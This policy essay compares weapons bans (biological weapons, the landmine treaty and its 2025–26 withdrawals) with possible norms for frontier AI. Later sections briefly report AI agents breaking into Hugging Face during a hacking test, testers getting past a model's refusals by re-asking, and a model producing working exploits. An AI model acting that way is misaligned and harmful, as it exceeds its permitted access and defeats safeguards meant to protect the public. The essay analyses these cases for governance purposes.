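Paxton and Yassif's introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the think tank NTI, summarises the most thorough public study of suspected biological weapons programmes since 1915. Of the 44 countries examined, 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Most of the 23 had given up their programmes by the time they joined the treaty, an example of the familiar selection effect in which states join treaties they already comply with. The United States, for example, was already complying when it ratified in 1975, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*.

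The treaty was signed in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but the number of programmes seems to have peaked in 1990, at possibly eight. The decline came largely from the Soviet collapse, Iraq's defeat and South Africa's change of government. The treaty was not the main cause of any of these events, though it gave Western governments a legal basis for complaining to Moscow.

Counting programmes may understate the treaty's effect, though, because many more countries had the necessary science by 1990. If the number of capable states tripled while the number of programmes only doubled, the share of capable states with a programme would have fallen by a third. Nobody has a reliable count of capable states, so this is only a possibility. The apparent decline since 1990 is also uncertain. Carus notes that many small programmes came to light only after they had ended, so some current ones may be missing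 from the count.

Governments believe that some secret biological weapons programmes exist. The U.S. State Department accuses Russia of an offensive programme that "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one in its *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the Washington Times (2025) reported. The department's 2024 report also raised concerns about Chinese military research on marine toxins, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists seven suspects: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia and Syria. The treaty covers toxins as well as germs, so if Russia poisoned Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, it broke this ban as well as the chemical one. The hawkish Washington think tank FDD (2026) complains that Russia has faced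 no meaningful penalties through the OPCW.

Russia makes accusations too. In May 2026 its envoy in Geneva alleged that Germany was running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats Germany's failure to submit its yearly declaration as support for the allegation, but a missing declaration is very weak evidence. In 2022 Russia made a similar complaint about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the UN Security Council declined to investigate. The American accusations are more credible, given the Soviet record and the closed laboratories, but the public evidence for them is also thin. Without inspections, governments can't easily disprove false accusations, and those that cheat can dismiss any accusation as propaganda.

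### Few weapons, and one very large programme

Cross and Klotz (2021) argue in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* that the treaty has strengthened the norm even though it has no means of enforcement. Known use of biological weapons since 1945 has been very limited. Carus (2015) reviewed the literature in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* and found that some of the reported cases never happened or have little evidence behind them. Few governments ever had these weapons, and according to Carus only two programmes were sophisticated enough to cause mass casualties over a large area.

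This restraint started well before 1972, so the treaty can't explain all of it. Germs act slowly and may infect the attacker's own side, and the states best able to make biological weapons mostly had nuclear ones. The older norm against use may also have contributed. Japan, whose attacks on China were by far the largest known use of biological weapons, had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol but not ratified it. The strongest evidence for the treaty's effect is how long the American renunciation has lasted. Presidents have repeatedly reversed each other's policies on landmines, but none has reopened the biological programme in 57 years. The treaty made reopening it more difficult, but presidents also had less reason to do so because the weapons were of doubtful value.

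On the unfavourable view, the number of governments that complied matters less than what the worst cheat was doing, because a single actor can cause a disaster with a contagious pathogen. Suppose a programme has a 1% chance each year of releasing a contagious agent that nobody can contain. Over 20 years, the chance of disaster from that programme is 18%. Three more programmes like it would raise the total to 55%, so a treaty that prevented those three would have done a great deal of good but still left an 18% chance of disaster.

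The Soviet programme did have accidents of this kind. Zilinskas reports that in the early 1970s, smallpox virus from an open-air test in the Aral Sea infected a scientist on a passing research ship. She carried it home to the port of Aralsk, where other people caught it and several died. Most Soviet citizens had been vaccinated, which helped the authorities contain the outbreak. Countries stopped routine vaccination around 1980, after the World Health Organization eradicated the disease. The Soviet Union kept working with smallpox as a weapon while a growing share of the world's population had no immunity.

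## When threatened members leave a ban

Russia lays landmines openly, and between December 2025 and February 2026 five of its neighbours became the first states to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union, by contrast, hid its biological weapons, so for years other governments didn't have to decide whether to stay in a treaty that their main enemy was ignoring.

### How one departure can lead to another

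When a holdout gains an advantage from a banned weapon, or seems to, the members it most threatens have a reason to reconsider the ban. The first member to leave takes most of the criticism. Others can then leave more easily, because governments have already failed to stop the first and because a former member may have opened a factory that will sell to them.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a riot that each person joins once enough others have. Suppose five states belong to a ban, and each has a threshold, which is the number of other states that must leave before it will leave too. A state with a threshold of 0 leaves whatever the others do, and one with a threshold of 5 never leaves, because there are only four others.

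| Situation | Thresholds of A, B, C, D and E | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Before the threat grows | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Nobody |
| The threat lowers every threshold by one | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | All five, one after another |
| The same, but B is slightly more reluctant | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | Only A |
| The same, but B and C agree to leave together | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | All five |

At first the ban looks stable, although four of the five members would leave if enough others did. A small change in the threat then makes all five leave. Decades without a departure are therefore weak evidence that members are content. If B needs to see two departures instead of one, only A leaves, so keeping one wavering state in the treaty can keep three others in it too. But B and C can restart the process by leaving together, since each then sees two departures, A's and the other's.

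### Five exits in eight weeks

Before moving to leave the landmine ban, Lithuania left the convention on cluster munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs. It gave notice in September 2024 and left on 6 March 2025, becoming the first state to leave that convention. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined it. Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland said in a joint statement that they "unanimously recommend withdrawing" from the landmine ban, as Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty* recorded. In April, Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement, and Latvia's parliament became the first to vote for withdrawal.

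| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five said they were leaving because the military threat from Russia had grown since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bejda, a Polish deputy defence minister, told reporters that his country had "no choice", according to Kyiv Post. All five had joined the treaty knowing that Russia was outside it, so Russia's refusal to join can't by itself explain why they left.

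It is hard to tell how far the departures caused one another. If the invasion had made each of the five states willing to leave alone, they would have left at about the same time without any influence on each other. The joint statement suggests that at least some of them preferred not to go alone, and Finland's announcement came only two weeks after it. However, Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, has said that information from Ukraine about how mines affected the fighting was one reason for leaving. The states probably left mainly because of the common threat, with their neighbours' decisions having more effect on the timing.

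The five states that left faced few political consequences, which would do little to deter a sixth. Human Rights Watch counted at least 22 members that expressed deep concern, and at least 80,000 people signed a petition against the withdrawals. When the members met in Geneva in December 2025, they recorded their "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak, as Abramson reports. The European Union, which funds mine clearance and campaigning against mines, did not condemn its own members, according to Amnesty International's *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe*.

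### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way because the treaty bars withdrawal during a war. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a withdrawal on 29 June 2025 and signed a law for it on 15 July, but Ukraine remained a member, so the government told the other members that month that it was suspending the treaty.

UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) sets out the case against suspending the mine ban treaty. The treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", a phrase borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it allows no reservations. The general law of treaties sometimes lets a state suspend its obligations after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, but negotiators banning a weapon of war must have foreseen war. Switzerland announced in October that it would object. In December the members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow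 the suspension of its operation", and asked Ukraine, which had not attended, to keep working with them.

The ruling doesn't seem to have stopped Ukraine from using mines. UN News (2025) reported signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including devices that drones had apparently dropped. A year later Landmine Monitor listed Ukraine among the states that had used mines, according to ABC News. The bar on wartime withdrawal has still kept Ukraine legally inside the treaty, and other members can hold it to its promise to clear its land.

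### Plans for millions of new mines

Poland stopped making anti-personnel mines in the mid-1980s. Deputy defence minister Paweł Zalewski confirmed that production would resume, Reuters reported in December 2025 (Erling, 2025, *Exclusive-Poland to start producing anti-personnel mines to lay along eastern border*). Poland wants the mines for East Shield, a programme to fortify its borders with Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, and may export some to Ukraine.

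Estimates of the quantity vary widely. Bejda spoke in March 2025 of up to a million. Polskie Radio cited a Polish newspaper's estimate of 1.2 to 1.5 million, based on how densely Russian forces had laid mines in Ukraine. Belma, the state-owned company that already makes other mines for the Polish army, told Reuters that it was preparing for demand of five to six million mines of all types, including anti-vehicle mines, or six to eight for every metre of the 800-kilometre border. Geekweek's interview with Belma's chief executive, *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*, put the planned purchase at more than ten million anti-personnel mines alone.

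None of these figures represents an order. Poland had placed no orders by December 2025, and in July 2026 it was still consulting manufacturers. Belma was then making about 100,000 mines of all types a year and said it could reach 1.2 million in 2026. Even if it reached that rate and made nothing else, it would need more than eight years to produce ten million.

Finland's plans are more definite. The army wants a million mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), a news agency story based on an interview with Mikkonen. About half a dozen companies could make them, but the army had signed no contracts by October. Some would go on or under the ground, and others would hang from trees with tripwires. Finland gave up similar mines when it joined the treaty and then destroyed about a million of them.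 It now wants roughly as many again, which is good evidence that membership had constrained it.

Lithuania and Finland told Reuters in 2025 that they expected to begin production in 2026, so the Finnish date has slipped by about two years. At the end of 2025 neither Latvia nor Estonia had announced production plans, though Latvian officials said their country could start quickly. Some of the new business may also be legal under the treaty. MILMAG's *Niewiadów Polska Grupa Militarna i fiński Forcit planują wspólną produkcję min Hailstorm* (1 December 2026) reported a memorandum between Polish and Finnish companies to make directional mines in Poland. These mines spray fragments in one direction, and the treaty permits them if a soldier sets them off, but not if the victim does.

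### The states that stayed or joined

Eight members of the mine ban treaty had a land border with Russia in 2024. Five have left, Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, and Norway and Belarus remain. Belarus is Russia's ally, so it has little need for mines on that border, but Norway belongs to NATO and faces the same potential enemy as Finland. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave and argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma attached to mines for armies and armed groups everywhere.

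Norway's position is also easier. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300. Norway hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and has paid for mine clearance ever since, so leaving would damage its reputation more. Romania, which borders Ukraine, has stayed too. These cases suggest that fear of Russia was close to necessary for leaving but not sufficient, and that a state's geography and past investment in the ban affect how much threat it will accept before leaving.

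The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and Lebanon in 2026, so total membership fell only from 164 at the start of 2025 to 162. That total makes the treaty look stronger than it is, since the Marshall Islands has no army and nobody expected Tonga to lay mines. Lebanon matters more because it borders Israel and Syria, both outside the treaty, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon joins mine ban treaty* (2026) notes that it joined during a crisis. A threatened state can evidently decide that the ban is worth accepting. Lebanon perhaps did so because it already has a great deal of mined land and little hope of stopping its stronger neighbour with more mines.

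No other state has left in the ten months since Poland did. In the model's terms, there seems to be a gap between the thresholds of the five that left and those of the members most likely to leave next. Nobody knows how wide that gap is, and an attack on a NATO country could close it.

### Would the mines help?

The governments that left the Ottawa Treaty want mines to slow an invasion until reinforcements arrive. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia's use of mines against an enemy that had renounced them created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

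In *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, Garbino and Anctil Avoine of the Swedish Defence University argue that the military case for leaving the landmine ban is weak. They say minefields delay an attacker only while defenders watch them and cover them with fire, and that large ones failed to stop offensives in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and 2023. Enemies can also dig up mines and use them, as the Allies did in 1942 with German and Italian minefields in Egypt. The ban still allows anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier fires by wire. The two researchers conclude that governments leave mainly to signal that they will do whatever it takes, and that this harms their own civilians living near the minefields.

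Garbino and Anctil Avoine's examples mostly involve attackers with control of the air or much better equipment. Russian minefields did a lot to stall Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023, when neither side controlled the air. Garbino and Anctil Avoine reply that few states are openly preparing for a war of trenches and attrition, but Poland and the Baltic states fear something close to that. The 2023 minefields mixed anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, though, and only anti-personnel mines are banned, so the relevant question is how much they add to anti-vehicle mines, drones and artillery. There is no good public estimate of that, but they probably add something, because they make it harder for soldiers on foot to clear a path or infiltrate.

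The signalling explanation fits Estonia and Latvia better than Finland, which has set aside money. But a government may also leave a ban just to have the choice later, even if it isn't ordering weapons now or trying to impress Russia.

### Disputing a norm's reach and rejecting it

Political scientists disagree about when such challenges destroy a norm. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn's *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) emphasises that unpunished violations invite more. The rule against submarines sinking merchant ships without warning collapsed in a similar way. Germany broke it early in the Second World War, Britain relaxed its own rules in 1940, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

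Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), pay more attention to what the challengers say. A government may accept a norm but dispute whether or how it applies to a particular case. Such disputes are normal and can strengthen the norm by making other governments clarify it. A government may instead deny that the norm is right, which is more likely to weaken it.

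Ukraine's suspension looks like a dispute about when the ban applies, since Ukraine says only that the ban shouldn't bind it during this war. But a ban on using mines matters mostly in war, so an exception for any country under attack would leave very little of it. The suspension did lead the members to state clearly that the treaty doesn't allow one. The five withdrawals were legal but went further, because those governments rejected a total ban as wrong for countries in their position, though they didn't reject the concern for civilians behind it. Mikkonen says that Finland will lay no live mines in peacetime and will record where it lays them in a war. Finland now resembles the non-members that defend their mines by appealing to the treaty's own concern for civilians. As the American case showed, a new government can quickly drop such limits.

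### When a breach justifies leaving

In a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) argues that leaving an arms treaty after a serious breach is reasonable when the treaty is a bargain between enemies, but often counterproductive when it tries to set a standard for everyone. When the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, it regained the right to deploy the kind of missile it had accused Russia of building in breach of the treaty. By contrast, a member that left the Chemical Weapons Convention because another member had used gas would gain the right to make a weapon it probably doesn't want, and would lose its access to inspections and to some of the chemical trade.

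Lippert puts the landmine ban among the universal treaties, but it fits that group less well than the chemical weapons ban does. Polish mines could slow Russian infantry whether or not Russia had mines of its own, which weakens the argument from asymmetry. They would not cancel out Russian mines, so leaving the ban doesn't restore a balance in the way that matching missiles might. A universal ban is therefore most likely to lose members when the weapon helps a defender directly. Chemical and biological weapons offer a threatened state much less, particularly one with powerful allies.

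### What slows unravelling

| Treaty | Notice before leaving | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Six months | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Cluster munitions | Six months | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Blinding lasers | One year | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Chemical weapons | 90 days | The state must cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests |
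| Biological weapons | Three months | The same |

The chemical and biological conventions are easier to leave than the landmine ban, yet no state has left either one. Whether members leave evidently depends less on the exit clause than on how much they want the weapon.

A notice period gives other governments time to offer something better. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave, but after talks with the United States it suspended the decision a day before it would have taken effect. Ten years later it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that only one day of notice was left. A good withdrawal clause would restart the notice period with each announcement. In 2025 none of the five governments changed its mind during the six months' notice, probably because other members criticised them instead of offering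 help with their defences. The threshold model suggests concentrating that help on the one or two states closest to leaving, before they can agree to leave together.

Bars on wartime withdrawal stop members from legally abandoning a rule when it would constrain them most directly, but they also encourage members who fear an attack to leave early. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance of invasion in the next ten years. If it could withdraw on the day of an attack, it might stay in the treaty, with a 90% chance of never needing to leave. If it couldn't withdraw once attacked, it would have to leave beforehand or lose the option. The bar can't fully explain early exits, though, because a government that wanted mines on the first day of a war would have to prepare in advance even without it.

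The requirement to destroy stocks has delayed Finland longer than the notice period did. Finland announced its decision in April 2025 and won't have new mines before 2028, and the notice took up only six months of that time. Most of the countries it buys arms from still belong to the treaty and can't make anti-personnel mines, so the remaining members are still slowing Finland down by leaving it with few foreign suppliers. That effect will weaken as the new factories open. Belma says the Baltic states have already shown interest in buying, and the next state to leave could order its mines from Poland.

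## Which conditions for a working ban hold for frontier AI

Weapons bans have generally worked better where makers needed outside supplies, where armies could manage without the weapon, and where other governments could detect violations. Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions.

| Condition | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
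| Value to the holder | Modest, higher for a weak defender | Low | Modest | Low for most states | Very high, military and commercial |
| Legal substitutes | Anti-vehicle mines, drones | Rangefinders, dazzlers | Ordinary explosives | Nuclear and conventional weapons | None for AI in general, some for narrow uses |
| Visibility of a breach | Usually visible | Visible if use is widespread | Attack visible, attacker often unclear | Rarely visible before use | Visible if the developer publishes the model |
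| Scarce inputs | None | Laser expertise, at first | Some ingredients | Experienced staff | Advanced chips |
| Capable actors | Almost any army | A few rich states, at first | States with a chemical industry | States with advanced biology | Fewer than ten developers |
| Ease of copying | Easy | Moderate | Moderate | Hard | Very easy after publication |
| Source of harm | Use | Use | Mainly use | Use or accident | Use, accident or the system's own actions |

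### An expensive thing to give up

Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, but frontier AI is worth far more to its owners because a company can sell the same model to hospitals, software firms and armies. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai was worth $7 billion when its shares began trading in January 2026 and $65 billion by July. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so investors must expect enormous growth.

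*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI at or beyond human level with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight conditions, and rates AI as less favourable for coordination on most of them. In these ratings, AI has "extreme" value and no substitutes, and developing it brings prestige, unlike gas, which brings shame. Dasdan thinks the greatest obstacle is that nobody can separate military AI from commercial AI, so a country that restricts one also restricts the other and loses productivity.

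The ratings are one person's judgement, and they cover AI as a whole rather than specific capabilities. A developer that keeps its model from helping to design pathogens can still sell the model to nearly all of its customers. The overall value of AI is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a general ban would hold, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a norm would hold against a narrow capability that hardly anyone pays for.

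### A few developers, months apart

A ban on frontier AI would have to cover far fewer capable actors than the landmine ban did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026 the best models from four American developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, scored between 155 and 159. Those from three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, scored between 150 and 152, about OpenAI's level in August 2025. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order within each group means little. Adding one or two others, such as China's DeepSeek, brings the total to eight or nine developers.

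The capability gap between these developers matters as much as their number. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), have measured this gap with their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking ability, as does one finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Comparison | Measured by | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
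| Chinese models behind American ones | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking only | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking only | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

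Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests, in which case the larger figures are closer to the truth. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was six to ten months in 2025, had narrowed. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's next model significantly less capable at hacking than the newest leading models, so it is not clear that the gap is still closing.

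These gaps limit how long American companies could delay a capability by themselves. If all of them stopped short of it and Chinese developers carried on at their present pace, the capability would arrive about seven months later than otherwise. Chinese developers partly depend on American ones, which would lengthen the delay.

### Copying and falling costs

Anyone can download an exact copy of an open-weight model within a day, whereas the Soviet institute that tried to copy another institute's anthrax weapon needed five years. The refusals that developers train into these models are a weak barrier. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

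Copied capabilities also get cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, cost $12.50 per task at list prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The price fell much less between a second pair of models released four months apart, from $15.17 to $6.12. Different companies set these prices, so they partly reflect business strategy. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, a broader Epoch AI analysis from March 2025, found that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The median was 50-fold, which means the price halves about every two months.

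Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A limit on a fixed capability therefore has to work even as more actors become able to ignore it each year. The landmine ban did not face this problem, because mines were cheap from the start.

### Seeing a breach before it does harm

Arms inspectors usually measure something physical. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to show that AI lacks a comparable physical measurement. Researchers can read every number inside a model and still disagree about what it might do.

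Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think governments can probably observe one another's main AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, though this could change. However, seeing a data centre doesn't reveal its purpose, just as seeing a fermenter didn't reveal what the Soviet Union was growing in it.

A dangerous ability may also appear without a new large training run. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as the previous version and got all of the improvement from post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines what a model can do. Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". An inspector who watched only for large new training runs would have missed this improvement.

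Publishing a model makes a breach much more visible, because anyone can download and test it. Outsiders can examine a company's unreleased models only if the company lets them. A norm against publishing certain capabilities would therefore be easier to check than a norm against having them, although the tests might come too late to prevent harm.

Penalties after an attack, like those for using gas, may deter people who choose to misuse a model. But OpenAI had not set out to attack anyone in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. A norm against using AI for cyberattacks would not obviously have covered the test. Similarly, the anthrax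 that leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed people although the army had not used it as a weapon. If a system can do serious damage while its developer is still testing it, a norm has to cover development as well as use.

### Chips as a bottleneck

A frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10–20% of the world's total.

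The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, says that since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to send such chips to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. Exporters can still get a licence to sell certain chips to China under conditions published in January (Federal Register, 2026). An exporter may ship no more than half as many of these chips to China as it ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

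Chinese developers could still rent chips in data centres owned by others. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if the data centre using them provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for American-owned customers.

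Early reports suggest that the pressure is working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for a new flagship model and that the rule could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. The rental price of one advanced Nvidia chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Prices can fall for other reasons, and a few weeks is too short to judge the rule. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a possible gap of up to nine months, which would be only two months more than the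 average since 2023.

Developers can get around the controls in several ways. They can use their existing chips more efficiently, and Z.ai says a new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters match others about three times as large or more. They can also rent chips through intermediaries or buy chips made in China. Another method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This saves a lot of research and computing, and American companies have been trying to block it. One of Reuters' sources partly attributed Z.ai's delay to these companies' increasingly effective safeguards.

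Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, makes trailing companies dependent on leading ones. They can't copy an ability from a model that lacks it, or from one that outsiders aren't allowed to use. So if the leading companies held back a dangerous capability, their rivals would lose a shortcut to it. By contrast, an army that stops making landmines doesn't make it harder for a rebel group to make its own.

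The chip controls, though, have a serious weakness as a way to spread a norm. They may slow some potential holdouts, but they don't give them a reason to comply. BIS (2026), the American export control agency, describes the purpose of its rule as protecting sensitive American technology. A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention gains access to ingredients that members can't sell to outsiders, but a Chinese developer that adopted every American safety practice would not qualify for more chips by doing so.

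The controls also do not affect the race among American companies, which can still buy chips. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more precautions without losing its lead when the runner-up falls further behind. But the main runners-up to each leading American developer are other American developers, only a few points away on Epoch AI's index.

### Three capabilities

A norm against **helping people make biological weapons** has the best chance of working. Almost no customers want this help, and the norm would extend a taboo that nearly every government already claims to accept. Many companies train their models to refuse such requests, which has little downside for them beyond annoying some biologists. But compliance is uneven. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and anyone who runs a copy of it can remove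 the safeguards.

It is less clear how much such help adds to the danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with help from AI models or with only the internet. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from genetic material. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that weapons work depends on skills learned through practice.

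The result offers limited reassurance. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could not rule out that AI help nearly doubles the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either. More importantly, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable. It also tested novices, while a trained biologist with a specific problem might gain more from the same advice. Because it takes only one person to make a contagious pathogen, even a small increase in the number of people who could succeed would matter a great deal.

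**Automated cyberattacks** are harder to prohibit because defenders need the same skills. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner fix it or help a criminal exploit it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI calls that argument overstated, saying that a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal gang can.

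Papadatos is probably right for the first months after a new ability appears, and Delangue may be right later, once the owners of important systems have fixed the flaws that the new models can find. This suggests a norm under which developers would give defenders early access and delay releasing the weights. Delay alone could do some good, because most cyberattacks are additive harms and each month of delay prevents some of them. But if one developer publishes the weights early, the delay ends for everyone.

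A ban on **AI that conducts AI research** would meet some of the conditions but not others. Very few developers have the chips and staff to use such AI at the frontier, which should make agreement easier. But it is enormously valuable to them, because a company whose models speed up its own research may pull ahead of all its rivals. It also needs the same coding and reasoning skills that customers pay for, so there is no obvious capability that developers could leave out. The work happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see it, and a system could cause the feared harm before anyone releases it. A few holdouts could therefore defeat the norm, and each developer would have a strong reason to hold out.

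### Does any stigma exist yet?

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, 64% thought that developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never create it.

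People can worry about AI without stigmatizing it. In Pew's survey, 62% of Americans said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, and probably few of them were ashamed of it. Developers openly advertise some of the capabilities that worry people. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Beijing statement of 2024 had listed AI that improves itself without explicit human approval among its red lines. OpenAI would presumably keep humans in charge, but its public goal still contrasts with germ weapons, for which no government has announced a target date since the 1930s. Dasdan's rating of prestige over stigma seems right for AI research.

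The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in was also limited. California sued OpenAI in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Judging by the headline, the complaint was about missing safeguards rather than about building agents that can hack. Governments at first treated landmines similarly and only regulated their use.

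Stigma can form quickly around a narrow use. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. His company X restricted the feature within days. Hardly anyone demanded an end to all image generation. The victims were easy to identify with, and the company could give up the feature without losing much business. The American companies that stopped making landmine parts didn't have much business to lose either.

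Hacking is a harder case, and the best evidence so far comes from Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. No American rule required this. Z.ai may have been responding to its American competitors, since OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights anyway.

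Z.ai gave up very little by waiting two weeks to release the weights, a short delay compared with the four to seven months by which its previous model trailed the frontier. Its warning that the model was dangerously capable, which it published with the model's hacking scores, was also good advertising. Still, the company evidently thought that releasing the weights immediately would look irresponsible. The American government has done little to strengthen the expectation that developers will wait, because its voluntary review of models for cyber risk doesn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web.

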